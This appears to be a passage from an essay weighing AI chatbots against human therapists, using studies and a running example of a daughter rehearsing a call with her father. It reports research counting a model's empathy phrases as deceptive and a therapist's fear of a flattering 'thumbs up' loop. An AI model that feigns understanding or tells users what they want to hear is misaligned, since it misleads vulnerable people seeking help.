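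Models look better in studies of single replies than in studies of whole sessions. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 people could rarely tell ChatGPT's replies to couple-therapy cases from those of 13 therapists, and they generally rated ChatGPT's higher. A model can evidently write a good therapist's reply, but the session studies suggest that it is worse at timing such replies and at staying silent.

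Cross and colleagues add that a client can become more fluent while feeling less, and can produce insights to avoid something painful. This can make reflection hard to identify in a chat log. While half watching television, the daughter might type a sentence about her father that would score a 6 on the Experiencing Scale. A therapist who had known her for months might notice how easily the sentence came to her, though Cross and colleagues have no data on how often therapists notice this.

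They also point out that some fear is realistic. A therapist would normally encourage a client with post-traumatic stress to go out after dark, but perhaps not if she lives in a dangerous neighbourhood. The daughter might avoid ringing her father because she dreads an awkward silence or because he becomes abusive when he drinks, and only the first is a good reason to practise the call.

### Witnesses, endings and responsibility

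After the daughter's psychodrama scene, a man in the group said that he had once walked out on his son. A model can write the same sentence, but it would not be about a real father and son. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) count even "I hear you" and "I understand" as deceptive when a model writes them. They worked with peer counsellors and psychologists to identify this and 14 other risks from 137 sessions, all with older models. Cross and colleagues describe staying with another person's suffering as perhaps the deepest human function in therapy.

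It is less clear how much a witness adds to reflection. In one of Cheng's experiments, all participants read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that the writer was a person. Those participants thought the reply was better and had more faith in the writer's integrity, by 1.09 points out of seven. But the supposed source did not significantly affect how much the reply changed participants' views of the dispute. This is only a hint, because reading advice about an imaginary quarrel is very different from crying in front of a group. But it suggests that the daughter might feel less heard by a model than by a person and still be swayed just as easily.

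A model can ask her to step out of her father's role, as the one in the refugee trials did, but it can't stop her from closing the app while she is still speaking as him. If she then stays away for a week, she may have rung her father and no longer need the app, or she may be lying awake. Cross and colleagues expect models to send reminders, review progress and flag possible deterioration. They leave it to the therapist to find out why a user has gone quiet and decide what to do.

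The therapist is also accountable for that decision. In the United States, states license therapists, and IFLScience's *AI chatbots found to violate ethical standards* quotes Iftikhar as saying that boards and malpractice rules can hold them liable for harm. Iftikhar said in October 2025 that no established regulatory framework did this for models acting as counsellors. Illinois had begun to regulate AI therapy that August with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals and forbids them to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients. On a plain reading, that would bar even a supervised tool like DIVI from Illinois clinics. Writing in September 2026, Cross and colleagues argue that therapists can delegate tasks to AI but not clinical responsibility, and that services, developers and regulators should share the blame where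 therapists lack the time or authority to overrule a system. Their proposal offers little to someone who used a chatbot with no therapist involved.

### What a model may do better

Many people would wait longer than the daughter's three weeks. The United States has about thirty psychologists for every 100,000 people, according to Iftikhar and colleagues, and training more is unlikely to change that much. A model is available at any hour. Scholich and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,800 people in which 24 percent had used language models for mental health needs, so for many people the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all.

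Some people also find it easier to talk to something that can't think less of them. Josek and colleagues' chairwork patients often complained of embarrassment, and someone using a chatbot at home has no audience. One therapist told Kuang and colleagues that ChatGPT had helped clients organise their thoughts before a session, and that this seemed to make them more comfortable talking. Another therapist feared that such comfort could lead to a "thumbs up" loop in which people hear what they want to hear, when part of therapy is learning to tolerate not feeling good.

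A model's clearest advantage may be repetition, since it can replay the scene long after Paul would tire of reaching for the radio. The daughter can be as cruel or clumsy as she likes without hurting anyone, and she could try the scene with a father who shouts, then with one who says nothing. But practice alone barely improved people's listening in the Lend an Ear experiment, so someone or something has to give her feedback between attempts.

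That could be her therapist. In Kuang's study, a therapist whose clients had been talking to ChatGPT asked them what they had discussed and how it had reached its conclusions. The daughter could play the kitchen scene five times on a Tuesday night and bring the transcripts on Thursday. Her therapist might notice that she changed the subject each time her father was about to answer.
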